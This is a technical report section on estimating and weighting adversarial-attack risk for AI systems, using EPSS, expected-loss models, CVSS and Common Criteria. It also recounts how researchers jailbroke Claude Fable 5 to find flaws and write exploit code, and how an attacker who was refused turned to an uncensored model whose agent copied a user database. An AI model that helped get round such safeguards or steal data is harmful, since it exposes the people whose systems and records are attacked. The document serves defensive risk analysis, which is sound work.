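A small error in the estimated share of attacks can reverse the decision to use a defence. Raff and colleagues compare an ordinary model that attacks always fool with a robust one on which attacks have no effect, and treat all errors as equally bad. If the ordinary model has accuracy *A* and a share *p* of its inputs are attacks, the robust model is worth using only if it loses less than *Ap* in accuracy. With *A* = 95%, that limit is 0.95 percentage points when *p* = 1% and 0.095 points when *p* = 0.1%, so a tenfold error in *p* changes the decision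 for any defence whose accuracy loss is between those two figures.

Forecasts by outsiders can be further off. In 2020 the consultancy Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. Apruzzese and colleagues quote this prediction, but they found nothing in their own search to suggest a share near 30%.

Raff and colleagues also recommend replacing part of the guess with a measurement. A company can have people carefully check a random sample of inputs. If a sample of 3,000 includes no attacks, and the reviewers would have recognised one, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that attacks make up less than 0.1% of inputs. This sets an upper bound on the frequency of all attacks together, but doesn't show how they are divided among tiers.

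### How computer security scores its forecasts

Forecasts about attackers can be tested. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a particular software flaw, and its developers compare the estimates with what attackers then do. Defenders often use EPSS alongside the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity, according to *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026).

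*Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) presented the first version of the system, which forecast exploitation in the year after a flaw became public. Users found a year too long for planning repairs, so later versions forecast exploitation over the next 30 days and update daily.

*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes how the third version works. Four organisations with sensors around the world supply records of which flaws attackers tried to exploit on which days. The records cover six and a half years, 192,035 published flaws and 6.4 million combinations of flaw and day. A model trained on these records predicts such attempts from 1,477 features of each flaw, such as its age, its vendor and whether anyone has published code that exploits it.

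To test the model, they trained it on data up to the end of October 2022, made forecasts on 1 December and checked them against the following 30 days. One measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(f_j - o_j)^2,$$

where *f*ⱼ is the forecast probability for flaw *j*, and *o*ⱼ is 1 if attackers tried to exploit it and 0 if they didn't. Lower is better. EPSS scored 0.0162, which Jacobs and colleagues call very low. But attackers targeted only about 4% of flaws that month, so a forecaster who gave every flaw a 4% chance would have scored about 0.04. EPSS therefore cut the error by about 60%, a real gain but a smaller one than the raw score suggests.

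To cover 82% of the flaws that attackers went on to target, a defender had to repair 58.1% of all published flaws when choosing by severity, but 7.3% when choosing by EPSS. The EPSS forecasts were also well calibrated across the range. For example, attackers targeted about 10% of the flaws with a forecast of 10%.

Empirical Security, which builds the model, reports in *EPSS V5 Is Here* that version 5, released in June 2026, scored 0.633 for ranking exploited flaws above others. Version 4 scored 0.514 on the same data, and random guessing would score about 0.025.

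EPSS doesn't forecast everything a tier weight would require. It estimates whether anyone will try to exploit a flaw, but not how many attempts there will be, who will make them or whether a particular company will be a target. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that it also doesn't account for harm. FIRST, the association behind EPSS, doesn't release the underlying data or the model, so outsiders can't reproduce the scores, though they can compare them with their own records of attacks.

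### What AI would need for the same

A comparable system for AI would need at least the following:

- **Common names for attacks.** Every published software flaw in EPSS has a public identification number. Jailbreaks have no equivalent, so two companies may count the same trick differently.
- **Shared records of attempts.** Several providers would have to record dated attempts, including failed ones, and pool them. Decoy chatbots could add attempts that no provider sees.
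- **Evidence of the tier.** Useful signs include how many related queries came first, how many accounts the attacker used and whether the prompt was already public.
- **A random sample of all traffic.** People would check it by hand to estimate what the automatic detectors miss.
- **Forecasts with a deadline.** The forecaster would publish them before the period begins and compare their accuracy with a simple rule, such as repeating last month's shares.

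The third item is probably the hardest. An attacker may spend weeks optimising a prompt on a surrogate model and then send it once, so to the provider the prompt looks like one a beginner pasted in. People who run open-weight models on their own computers leave no provider logs.

A more modest first step would be to copy EPSS closely and forecast whether anyone will use each known jailbreak technique against a participating provider in the next 30 days. This wouldn't produce tier weights, but it would show whether such forecasts work for AI. Scoring them would require enough recorded attacks. Jacobs (2025), in *Introducing EPSS Version 4*, reports evidence that attackers exploit about 12,000 flaws a month, whereas Apruzzese and colleagues' two searches of the incident database found at most eight matches.

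### Undetected attacks

Even a large shared record would contain only the attacks that somebody detected. The EPSS sensors detect attacks they have been programmed to find, mostly ones that arrive over public networks. They miss new methods and attacks that require physical access. If attacks from the stronger tiers are harder to detect, the weights for those tiers will be too low.

Let *w*ᵢ be the true weight of tier *i* and *d*ᵢ the share of its attempts that the provider detects. The share of tier *i* in the provider's records is then

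$$\hat{w}_i = \frac{w_i\,d_i}{\sum_j w_j\,d_j}.$$

Suppose 1,000 attempts include 900 by no-box attackers, 90 by black-box attackers and 10 by white-box attackers. If the provider detects 80%, 40% and 5% of them respectively, its records will contain on average 720, 36 and 0.5 attempts. The white-box share will then appear to be 0.07% instead of 1%, which is too low by a factor of about 15.

A provider that knew its detection rates could divide by them to correct the shares. It can estimate these rates by having its own testers send attacks from each tier and counting how many its monitoring catches, but this covers only attacks the testers thought of. The correction is also weak when the records contain no attacks from a tier. With a 5% detection rate, as many as 60 attempts could plausibly all go undetected, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

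### Rare attackers who do most of the harm

Suppose 1 attempt in 1,000 comes from a group whose attempts each do 10,000 times as much harm, on average, as anyone else's. That group then causes about 91% of the expected harm, so the total depends almost entirely on how often the group appears, which is the frequency with the least data behind it. A sample of 10,000 attempts would include about ten from this group, but by chance it could include 4 or 17, and the estimated total with 17 would be three to four times the total with 4.

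Even if a sample of 10,000 attempts included none of these attackers, that would only put the group's weight below 0.03%, and at 0.03% the group would still cause three times as much harm as everyone else combined.

Cisco Talos' cases give some reason to expect harm to be this uneven, although they don't measure it. Talos found that attackers' existing skill largely determined what they could do with AI. The man with the traffic-flooding tool controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions but struggled to keep his software working. The operators of a toolkit called Hephaestus ran campaigns over several months in which AI agents broke into systems without human help. A count of attackers would give both cases the same weight.

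### Attackers who respond to the defence

Better data would reduce the two previous problems but would not remove a third, which is that attackers choose their methods after seeing what works. The plain claims of permission in Talos' logs may be common because they succeed. If models stopped accepting them, some of the same people would try something else, and the old logs would no longer describe what those people do.

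A 2021 contest shows this kind of choice on a small scale. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would accept them, and ties went to whoever used fewer queries. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the winning team had planned to copy the detectors, which takes many queries, but changed its plan when it saw that the leader had used only a few hundred. Two people spent 42 days on the problem, and the team won with 320 queries. The third-place contestant worked alone and needed 608 queries but only 12 days. The rules penalised queries but not time, so the winners used more time to save queries.

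The effect on tier weights can be large. In this invented example, each attacker makes one attack before the provider bans them, and picks the method with the highest expected return:

$$\text{return} = (\text{chance of success} \times \text{gain from success}) - \text{cost}.$$

Of 1,000 potential attackers, 900 are casual and would each gain $100 from a successful attack. The other 100 are professionals who would each gain $1,000. The provider then blocks most published jailbreaks, which cuts the no-box success rate from 20% to 2% and changes nothing else.

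| Method | Cost | Chance of success | Return for a casual attacker | Return for a professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-box, before the change | $5 | 20% | **$15** | **$195** |
| No-box, after the change | $5 | 2% | −$3 | $15 |
| Black-box, before and after | $200 | 35% | −$165 | **$150** |
| White-box, before and after | $5,000 | 95% | −$4,905 | −$4,050 |

Before the change, everyone uses published jailbreaks and 200 attacks succeed, 20 of them by professionals. Even perfect logs would give the provider a no-box weight of 100%. If the provider assumes that this weight and the number of attackers will stay the same, it will expect 20 successes after the change.

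Instead, the casual attackers give up, because every method now loses them money. The professionals switch to the black-box method and succeed 35 times, so the black-box weight goes from 0% to 100%. The change still cuts successful attacks from 200 to 35, but the provider's forecast was too low by almost half. Successful attacks by professionals also rise from 20 to 35, which matters if their attacks do more harm than casual attackers' do.

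The white-box tier remains empty in this example only because no attacker values a success highly enough. An attacker who valued one at more than $8,000 would choose that tier both before and after the change. So a tier with zero weight in past logs may not be safe to ignore if the value of a successful attack is rising or its cost is falling.

It may be better to forecast who the attackers are, what they stand to gain and how much they can spend, and then use each method's measured success rate and cost to predict which one they would choose. Those forecasts would need less revision after each change to the defence, but the gains are hard to estimate, and attackers don't always choose the method with the best return. Many would also try the cheapest method first and try another only if it failed.

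An attacker can also switch to another system after a refusal, and the refusal would then look like a successful defence in the first provider's logs. One attacker in Talos' logs wanted to find flaws in apps that run inside the Telegram messaging service. When the model refused, he switched to an uncensored one, and his AI agent then copied a database with details of more than 1,300 users.

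## Combining the tiers into one risk figure

Computing a single risk figure means multiplying each tier's measured success rate by the tier's weight and by the harm a successful attack does. Attacking the system can't measure the weight or the harm, so anyone who computes the figure should also work out how wrong those two numbers would have to be to change the decision.

### The expected-loss formula

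Let *N* be the number of attack attempts expected in a period. For tier *i*, let *w*ᵢ be its weight, *p*ᵢ the success rate of its best attack and *h*ᵢ the average harm per success. The expected loss is

$$L = N\sum_i w_i\,p_i\,h_i .$$

Suppose a photo site must choose between two image filters, A and B. It expects 100,000 attempts a year to get past the filter, and each success costs it $100. All the figures are invented.

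| Tier | Share of attempts | Success against A | Success against B | Contribution to A's total | Contribution to B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-box | 90% | 2% | 8% | 1.800% | 7.200% |
| Black-box | 9% | 10% | 20% | 0.900% | 1.800% |
| Gray-box | 0.9% | 35% | 30% | 0.315% | 0.270% |
| White-box | 0.1% | 95% | 60% | 0.095% | 0.060% |
| **All attempts** | **100%** | | | **3.1%** | **9.3%** |

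B is better by the worst-case number, because the strongest attacker beats it 60% of the time and beats A 95% of the time. But A is better by the weighted sum, with an expected loss of $311,000 a year compared with $933,000 for B. The worst-case comparison depends on the white-box row, which makes up only 3% of A's expected loss.

An "attempt" has to mean the same thing in the weights as in the success rates. If testers allowed a black-box attacker 1,000 queries per picture, one attempt is all of those queries together. If a site weighted the tiers by the queries in its logs instead, the black-box tier could seem to make up almost all the traffic, because out of 1,000 attempts, the 900 no-box ones would produce 900 queries and the 90 black-box ones up to 90,000. The site also can't use a single-query success rate for an attacker who retries. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in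 Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) found that models that look robust to one try can become much riskier over many, and that the ranking of attacks can reverse as the number of tries grows.

The harm term *h*ᵢ should be the average over successful attacks, not over all attackers, because attackers who succeed more often may also do more harm. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, criticised a similar formula used to protect US infrastructure against terrorism, partly because it ignores correlations between its terms. Suppose half of a tier's attackers succeed 18% of the time and do $190 of harm per success, while the other half succeed 2% of the time and do $10. Multiplying the average success rate (10%) by the average harm across attackers ($100) gives $10 per attempt, but the true figure is $17.20. The average harm over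 successful attacks is $172, and multiplying that by 10% gives the correct figure.

The harm also depends on what the system is connected to. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues for assessing the risk of a whole deployment, including its data, tools and human oversight, because two products built on the same model can have very different security. A model's developer therefore can't supply *h*ᵢ for every customer.

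A site that has no forecast of its attackers still makes one if it weights the tiers equally. Here, equal weights imply that a quarter of all attackers have complete knowledge of the filter. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, defines total risk as a weighted sum over types of attack, with weights based on frequency or attackers' presumed motives, and allows equal weights in a related measure of robustness. For the two filters, equal weights give average attack success rates of 35.5% for A and 29.5% for B, so B ranks as safer. But the ranking depends on how finely the site divides its tiers. If it split the no-box and black-box tiers into three each, with the same success rates, the averages would be 20.8% for A and 21.8% for B, and A would rank as safer.

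### When the order changes

Let *w* be the white-box share, and keep the other three shares in proportion. Those three tiers together have an average success rate of 3.02% against A and 9.28% against B. The success rates over all attempts are then

$$S_A = 0.0302\,(1-w) + 0.95\,w, \qquad S_B = 0.0928\,(1-w) + 0.60\,w .$$

Setting them equal gives 0.35*w* = 0.0626(1 − *w*), so *w* is about 15%, and B is better above that share. The site forecasts 0.1%, so an error in the forecast would change the choice on its own only if the true share were about 150 times higher.

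The harm can change it as well. Suppose a white-box success does *h* times the harm of any other, and the shares stay as forecast. The two filters are equal when

$$0.03015 + 0.00095\,h = 0.0927 + 0.0006\,h,$$

which gives an *h* of about 179. If gray-box successes do the same extra harm as white-box ones, a factor of about 79 is enough, because B is also slightly better against gray-box attackers.

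Errors in the share and in the harm multiply each other. Combining the two calculations gives the condition for B to be better:

$$h\cdot\frac{w}{1-w} > 0.179 .$$

| White-box share of attempts | Harm of a white-box success, relative to others, above which B is better |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,789 times |
| 0.1% | 179 times |
| 1% | 18 times |
| 5% | 3.4 times |
| 15% | about the same harm |

If the true white-box share were 1% instead of 0.1%, a harm ratio of 18 would be enough. Either error is plausible, because providers seldom detect white-box attackers, who may want something much more valuable than other attackers do.

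The 15% figure also depends on the mix of the other attackers. It would be about 22% if the others were all black-box. If they were all gray-box, B would be better even with no white-box attackers.

### When everyone gets the white-box attack

So far each tier has had its own success rate. Suppose somebody with white-box access turns the best attack on each filter into a free program. Every attacker can then do what only one in a thousand could do before, so the success rate for all attempts becomes 95% against A and 60% against B. The site's expected loss becomes $9.5 million a year with A and $6 million with B. The attackers are the same people as before, so even a perfect forecast of who they are would not have prevented the error in the earlier loss estimate.

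The site can include this possibility by estimating how long such tools would work before it blocks them. If attempts arrive at a steady rate, A is still the better choice if the tools work for fewer than about 55 days a year. If a tool appears only for A, the limit is about 25 days. Both limits are probably too high, because a free tool tends to attract more attackers.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, worked through the same problem for an AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. They replaced separate tiers with a continuous range of effort. If *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* the damage per success, *p*(*t*) the chance of success after spending time *t*, and *f*(*t*) the distribution of time that attackers will spend, the annual risk is

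$$R = a\,D\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt .$$

Safeguards lower this risk by using up the attacker's time. Suppose someone needs answers to 20 requests, which would take 10 days with an unprotected assistant, and getting past the safeguards takes another 10 days. That person's chance of success after 20 days is then what it would have been after 10. Anyone who gives up before day 20 gets less far. Clymer and colleagues then subtract the risk that would exist without the assistant, to find how much the assistant adds. (Their printed formula for that baseline uses the success curve of the unprotected assistant, evidently by mistake.)

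The paper lists the model's assumptions and says that some are false, though a developer can choose values that err on the side of caution. One assumption is that attempts are independent, which fails when attackers share a jailbreak. The paper therefore also simulates a universal jailbreak suddenly becoming available to everyone. In its example, risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit, so a promise to respond within one month was enough.

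That delay exists because an attempt in their model takes weeks or months. The photo site would have no such delay, since each picture does its harm as soon as the filter accepts it. Clymer and colleagues call their work a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, so developers shouldn't apply the three-month figure to other systems. But any developer can rerun its own calculation with every tier's success rate set to the white-box rate.

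### A cost-benefit model, and the "impractical" label

Raff and colleagues used expected loss in 2023 to decide whether a company should build a robust model at all. The model in their paper includes ordinary mistakes as well as attacks. Let α be the ordinary model's accuracy, *z* the accuracy lost by making it robust, and *p* the share of inputs that are attacks. Let *c*ₙ be the cost of an ordinary error, *c*ₐ the cost of an error caused by an attack, and *D* the extra training cost per prediction. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that none fools the robust one, which still makes its usual errors. The costs per prediction are

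$$\text{ordinary: } c_n(1-p)(1-\alpha) + c_a\,p, \qquad \text{robust: } \big[c_n(1-p) + c_a\,p\big](1-\alpha+z) + D .$$

The robust model is cheaper when

$$c_a\,p\,(\alpha - z) > c_n\,(1-p)\,z + D .$$

(This is a corrected version. One of the printed equations lacks a factor of *z*, and another has a minus sign where a plus belongs, but the break-even results for equal costs are right.)

If both kinds of error cost the same and training costs nothing extra, this is the limit from the previous section, *z* < α*p*, or 0.95 percentage points for a 95% accurate model with 1% attacks. Extra training costs lower that limit. Suppose robust training costs an extra $50,000, spread over 10 million predictions. If the robust model loses 0.5 points of accuracy, it pays for itself when an error costs more than $1.11. If it loses 0.9 points, an error must cost more than $10.

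Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies shouldn't build robust models. That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that an attack does as much harm as an ordinary error. If an attack does 10 times as much harm, the acceptable accuracy loss rises from 0.95 points to 8.7, and at 100 times it rises to 47.7. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the harms can differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudster moves a loan abroad and nobody can recover it.

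The all-or-nothing assumption has the opposite effect. Choosing filter A over B lowers the success rate of attacks by 6.2 percentage points, not the 100 that the assumption implies. If 1% of uploads are attacks and all errors are equally harmful, that gain justifies losing only about 0.06 points of accuracy on ordinary pictures.

Raff and colleagues made a grid of three kinds of attack and three threat models to estimate the inputs. Poisoning means tampering with the training data, inversion means extracting the data or copying the model, and evasion means altering an input so that the model gets it wrong.

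| | Black-box | Gray-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Inversion and model stealing | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

"Unrealistic" attacks are unlikely unless the defender is negligent. "Solvable" attacks have a good remedy other than a robust model, such as adding random noise to protect private data. "Impractical" attacks require so much information that getting it isn't worthwhile for the attacker. Every entry in the white-box column is labeled "impractical" and has a probability of about zero.

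Their own case studies give the label some support. None of the eight incidents and demonstrations they examined was a malicious white-box attack, although they class four as white-box. In one of those four, the Cylance case, the researchers told the company what they had found. In another, a badly configured server exposed a face recognition service's code and training data to anyone, but the paper reports no attack that used them. The other two were academic demonstrations, a printed patch worn on a hat and a sound that fools voice identification. The largest loss came from a black-box attack, in which fraudsters used deepfakes to get past a Chinese tax office's face recognition and took $77 million.

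The reason given for the label is weaker. In the Cylance and face recognition cases, the information was easy to get, since anyone could buy the product or visit the server. The same is true of any open-weight model. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 4.1% of systems were open to white-box evasion, which is low but not close to zero.

Raff and colleagues, like NIST, define a white-box attacker as having the training data. Someone who downloads an open-weight model usually doesn't have it, so they would fall in the gray-box column, where evasion is "realistic". Yet Raff and colleagues count owning a copy of Cylance as white-box, even though that doesn't supply the training data either. A reader who applies the grid's "impractical" label to anyone who holds the weights will underestimate the risk.

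Raff and colleagues qualify their conclusion. They expect attacks on models to become the easiest way in as companies fix their other weaknesses, and they advise governments, banks and suppliers of widely used models to take robustness seriously now. The label therefore suits only models that stay on well-guarded servers and that few people would profit from attacking.

### Measures between the average and the worst case

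Expected loss doesn't distinguish between risks that have the same average but different spreads. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) illustrates this with two bets, one that wins or loses 1 with equal probability and one that wins or loses 10. Both average zero, but many people would refuse the larger one. Several measures give bad outcomes extra weight without depending only on the worst one.

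Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, proposed the *q*-norm. They apply it to a classifier's loss, a penalty for wrong or uncertain answers, over all the small changes that someone might make to a picture. Applied to tiers instead, it becomes

$$S_q = \Big(\sum_i w_i\,p_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/q} .$$

With *q* = 1 this is the ordinary weighted average. As *q* grows, higher success rates count for more, and in the limit only the highest counts. For the filters, *q* = 3 gives 11.0% for A and 11.8% for B, so A is still slightly better. With *q* = 4 the figures are 17.6% and 14.0%, so B is better.

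Rice and colleagues found a similar reversal in real CIFAR-10 image classifiers. A normally trained model did better than one trained to resist attack when the changes to the images were random, and much worse when an attacker chose them. At *q* = 1, the normal model had a loss of 0.453 and the other model had 0.733. At *q* = 10, the losses were 0.841 and 0.734, and under a direct attack they were 18.1 and 1.4.

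The difficulty is choosing *q*. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, object that *q* has no clear relationship to how robust a model is. A site manager would struggle to say whether 3 or 4 suits the business better, even though the choice of filter depends on *q*.

Robey and colleagues use conditional value at risk instead, a measure from finance that averages over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. To apply it to the filters, rank the attempts by their tier's success rate and average over the most dangerous ones. The most dangerous 1% consists of all the white-box and gray-box attempts, and gives

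$$\frac{0.001\times 0.95 + 0.009\times 0.35}{0.01} = 41\%\ \text{for A}, \qquad \frac{0.001\times 0.60 + 0.009\times 0.30}{0.01} = 33\%\ \text{for B}.$$

Over the most dangerous 10% of attempts, the average success rate is 13.1% against A and 21.3% against B. The order changes at 1.8%, so B is better for a site that cares only about the most dangerous 1.8% of attempts or fewer. A manager can at least understand that threshold. A report should state that it is ranking tiers. If it ranked single attempts by whether they succeeded, the worst 1% would all be successes for both filters, and both would score 100%.

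These measures still depend on the distribution used to compute them, and results for random changes can be a misleading guide to performance under attack. Robey and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to withstand most random changes to a picture instead of all possible ones. It classified 88.55% of pictures correctly under at least 99% of random changes, compared with 82.32% for a standard model trained against attacks. Under attack, the new model's accuracy fell to 0.71% and the standard model's to 47.07%. The changes that fool the new model are rare, but an attacker searches for them. A small probability of failure under random noise is therefore not a sound basis for a tier's weight.

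### The worst result over plausible weights

Instead of picking one set of weights, a site can pick a range and calculate the highest expected loss within it:

$$L_{\max} = N\,\max_{w \in W}\,\sum_i w_i\,p_i\,h_i ,$$

where *W* is the set of weights that the site considers plausible. If *W* contains a single forecast, this is the ordinary expected loss. If it contains every possible set of weights and the harms are equal, the most successful tier gets all the weight, which brings back the worst-case number.

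Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, recommend this approach because attackers may know things that the defender doesn't. In their example, a terrorist can attack one of two ports, with a 30% chance of success at the first and 60% at the second. Given what the defender knows, an attack on the second port is a sound forecast, so the defender puts all the protection there. But suppose the terrorist can find out beforehand whether an attack on the second port would work, and switches to the first if it wouldn't. Protecting only the second port then saves 540,000 lives on average, while dividing the same budget between the two saves 576,000.

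For the filters, suppose the white-box share could be anywhere from zero to some upper limit, with the other shares in proportion. Both filters do worst at the upper limit:

| Upper limit on the white-box share | Highest success rate, A | Highest success rate, B | Better by this rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.1% | 9.3% | A |
| 1% | 3.9% | 9.8% | A |
| 10% | 12.2% | 14.4% | A |
| 20% | 21.4% | 19.4% | B |
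| 100% | 95% | 60% | B |

A is better whether the share is 0.1% or 1%, so the site no longer has to decide between them. It only has to decide whether the share could plausibly exceed 15%, which is much easier.

The rule is cautious because it uses only the top of the range. With a limit of 20%, it selects B, which is 2 percentage points better if the share is 20% but more than 6 points worse if the share is near zero. A site that thinks 20% is barely possible might reasonably keep A.

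Conditional value at risk is a special case of this rule. Averaging over the most dangerous 1% of attempts gives the same result as letting each tier's share rise to as much as 100 times its forecast. For the filters, that means 10% white-box and 90% gray-box attempts, which again gives 41% for A and 33% for B. Few sites would consider that mix plausible, so setting a separate range for each tier is usually better.

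### What to publish

The single figure is the least informative part of the calculation, because readers can't recover the success rates from it or replace the weights with their own. A report should give each tier's success rate, the weights and where they came from, the harm assumed for each tier, and the point at which the choice changes. For the two filters it might read:

The best attacks found succeeded against filter A on 2% (no-box), 10% (black-box), 35% (gray-box) and 95% (white-box) of pictures, and against filter B on 8%, 20%, 30% and 60%. Based on a year of its logs, the site expects attackers in these tiers to make 90%, 9%, 0.9% and 0.1% of attempts, though the logs probably miss some of the strongest attackers. With these shares, attackers succeed in 3.1% of attempts on A and 9.3% on B, so A is the better choice if every success does equal harm. B becomes the better choice if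 white-box attackers make more than about 15% of attempts, if a white-box success does more than about 179 times the harm of any other, or if public tools based on the white-box attacks work for more than about 55 days a year.

The 15% point of change needs a margin of error too, because it depends on measured success rates. If the site tested each filter on its own sample of 200 pictures, sampling error in the no-box row alone could put that point anywhere from about 7% to 22%. A better attack on either filter would also move it.

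*MATRA* (2026), a threat-modelling method for AI agents, already reports both the risk from the single easiest attack path and the total exposure over all feasible paths. Several moderately easy paths can add up to a serious risk that the first figure would not show.

Publishing a forecast can also make it wrong. Brown and Cox imagine a defender who ranks five possible attacks by likelihood and an attacker who reads the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two, expecting the defender to have prepared for them, and the bottom two, which may be too hard, so the attack ranked third becomes the most likely. A site worried about this could show its weights only to an auditor and publish everything else. The 15% threshold comes from the test results, not from the site's forecast of the white-box share, so it would still hold if attackers changed tiers in response, provided the other shares stayed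 in the same proportion to one another.

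## Scoring the severity of individual attacks

A developer that learns of a new jailbreak may have only hours to decide whether to patch the model, switch it off or wait. A risk figure for the whole system is little help with that decision, so people rate the severity of the attack itself, in bands such as low or critical. Computer security has two long-established schemes for this.

### Common Criteria: adding up the attacker's effort

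The Common Criteria are an international standard under which independent laboratories test security products such as smart cards and firewalls. The evaluation manual that goes with them rates an attack by its "attack potential", meaning the effort and resources it requires. The evaluator picks one level for each of five factors and adds the points. Version 3.1 of the manual uses these values:

| Factor | Points |
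|---|---|
| Time | Up to one day 0, one week 1, two weeks 2, one month 4, two months 7, three months 10, four months 13, five months 15, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke 9 |

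A total of up to 9 points is rated basic, 10 to 13 enhanced-basic, 14 to 19 moderate, 20 to 24 high, and 25 or more beyond high. If the easiest attack that works on a product scores 20, the product resists attackers of moderate potential but not those of high potential.

Two invented attacks on the photo-sharing site's gun filter illustrate the scoring. In the first, an expert (6 points) spends three weeks (4) sending queries to the filter, which counts as moderate access (4). The expert uses public information and standard equipment, which add nothing, so the total is 14. In the second, an expert (6) has obtained the site's private training photos, which count as sensitive knowledge (7). The expert trains a surrogate model, prepares the pictures on it within a week (1) and needs the real filter only briefly (1). The total is 15, so both attacks are rated moderate.

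These attackers resemble tiers Q and D, which have no natural order because each has something the other lacks. The points rank them only because the manual treats sensitive knowledge as equivalent to two months of work. The second score also depends on the training photos staying secret. If somebody posted them online, the score would fall from 15 to 8, which counts as basic, even though the filter hadn't changed.

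Attack potential does not measure harm. An attack that reveals a card's serial number and one that empties the owner's bank account get the same score if they take the same effort.

### CVSS: a formula for software flaws

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) combines ease of attack and harm into a score from 0 to 10 for each software flaw, with bands from low to critical. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* describes the three groups of metrics in CVSS. Base metrics cover the flaw's fixed properties. Temporal metrics change over time, for example when somebody publishes a patch or an exploit. Environmental metrics adjust the score to a particular organisation.

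In version 3.1, the base score of a flaw that affects only the program containing it is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10:

$$\text{impact} = 6.42\,\big[1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A)\big], \qquad \text{exploitability} = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI .$$

*C*, *I* and *A* stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss and 0.56 for a high one. The other four terms cover where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a user has to do something. A flaw that anyone on the internet can easily exploit, with high losses of all three kinds, has an impact of 5.87 and an exploitability of 3.89. It scores 9.8, which is rated critical. If a user must first click on something, *UI* falls from 0.85 to 0.62 and the score drops to 8.8, which is rated high.

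Spring, Hatleback and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University complained in *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018) that the formula, with numbers such as 0.62 and 6.42, had neither a formal nor an empirical justification. Its inputs were ordered categories such as "low" and "high", and the designers had turned these into numbers and done arithmetic on them without explaining how they chose the numbers. Version 4.0, released in 2023, replaced the formula. Its designers sorted the possible combinations of metrics into 270 groups and had experts compare the groups for severity. The scores now come from a documented procedure, but it is based on expert opinion rather than observed harm.

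Changing the formula doesn't answer the other main criticism, that severity isn't risk. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a July 2026 newsletter article, points out that the score doesn't show whether anyone exploits the flaw or whether outsiders can reach the affected machine. It cites research that found that repairing flaws by CVSS severity alone was no better than picking them at random. That is probably too harsh, because in the 2023 evaluation of EPSS, the system that forecasts exploitation, choosing flaws by severity took less repair work than random choice would have, though far more than choosing by forecast. According to Resilient Cyber, the US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and uses a decision tree instead.

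### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Until the summer of 2026, AI developers had no agreed scale for scoring the severity of jailbreaks. The lack of one mattered when a single jailbreak led the US government to restrict a commercial model.

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, with filters meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. On 12 June, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both versions for everyone.

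The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model. According to the report, the order came after Anthropic didn't immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. The administration described its source as a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic says the administration's letter to it gave no specifics, so outsiders know the government's case mostly from secondhand accounts.

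Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The statement called the jailbreak narrow and said it essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The demonstration Anthropic had reviewed turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic added that every developer's safeguards are vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so a policy of recalling models over them would stop almost all new releases.

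Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) reported that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, which the earlier statement hadn't mentioned. Anthropic had since tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

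These tests are good evidence that the reported answers gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have made possible on a harder codebase. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos-class models, but the published evidence for that comes from the company itself. Anthropic also described the episode as routine defensive work, yet its list of blocked uses, published soon afterwards, puts exploit development under "high-risk dual use". The demonstration code seems to fall into that category, even if weaker models could write it too.

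The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

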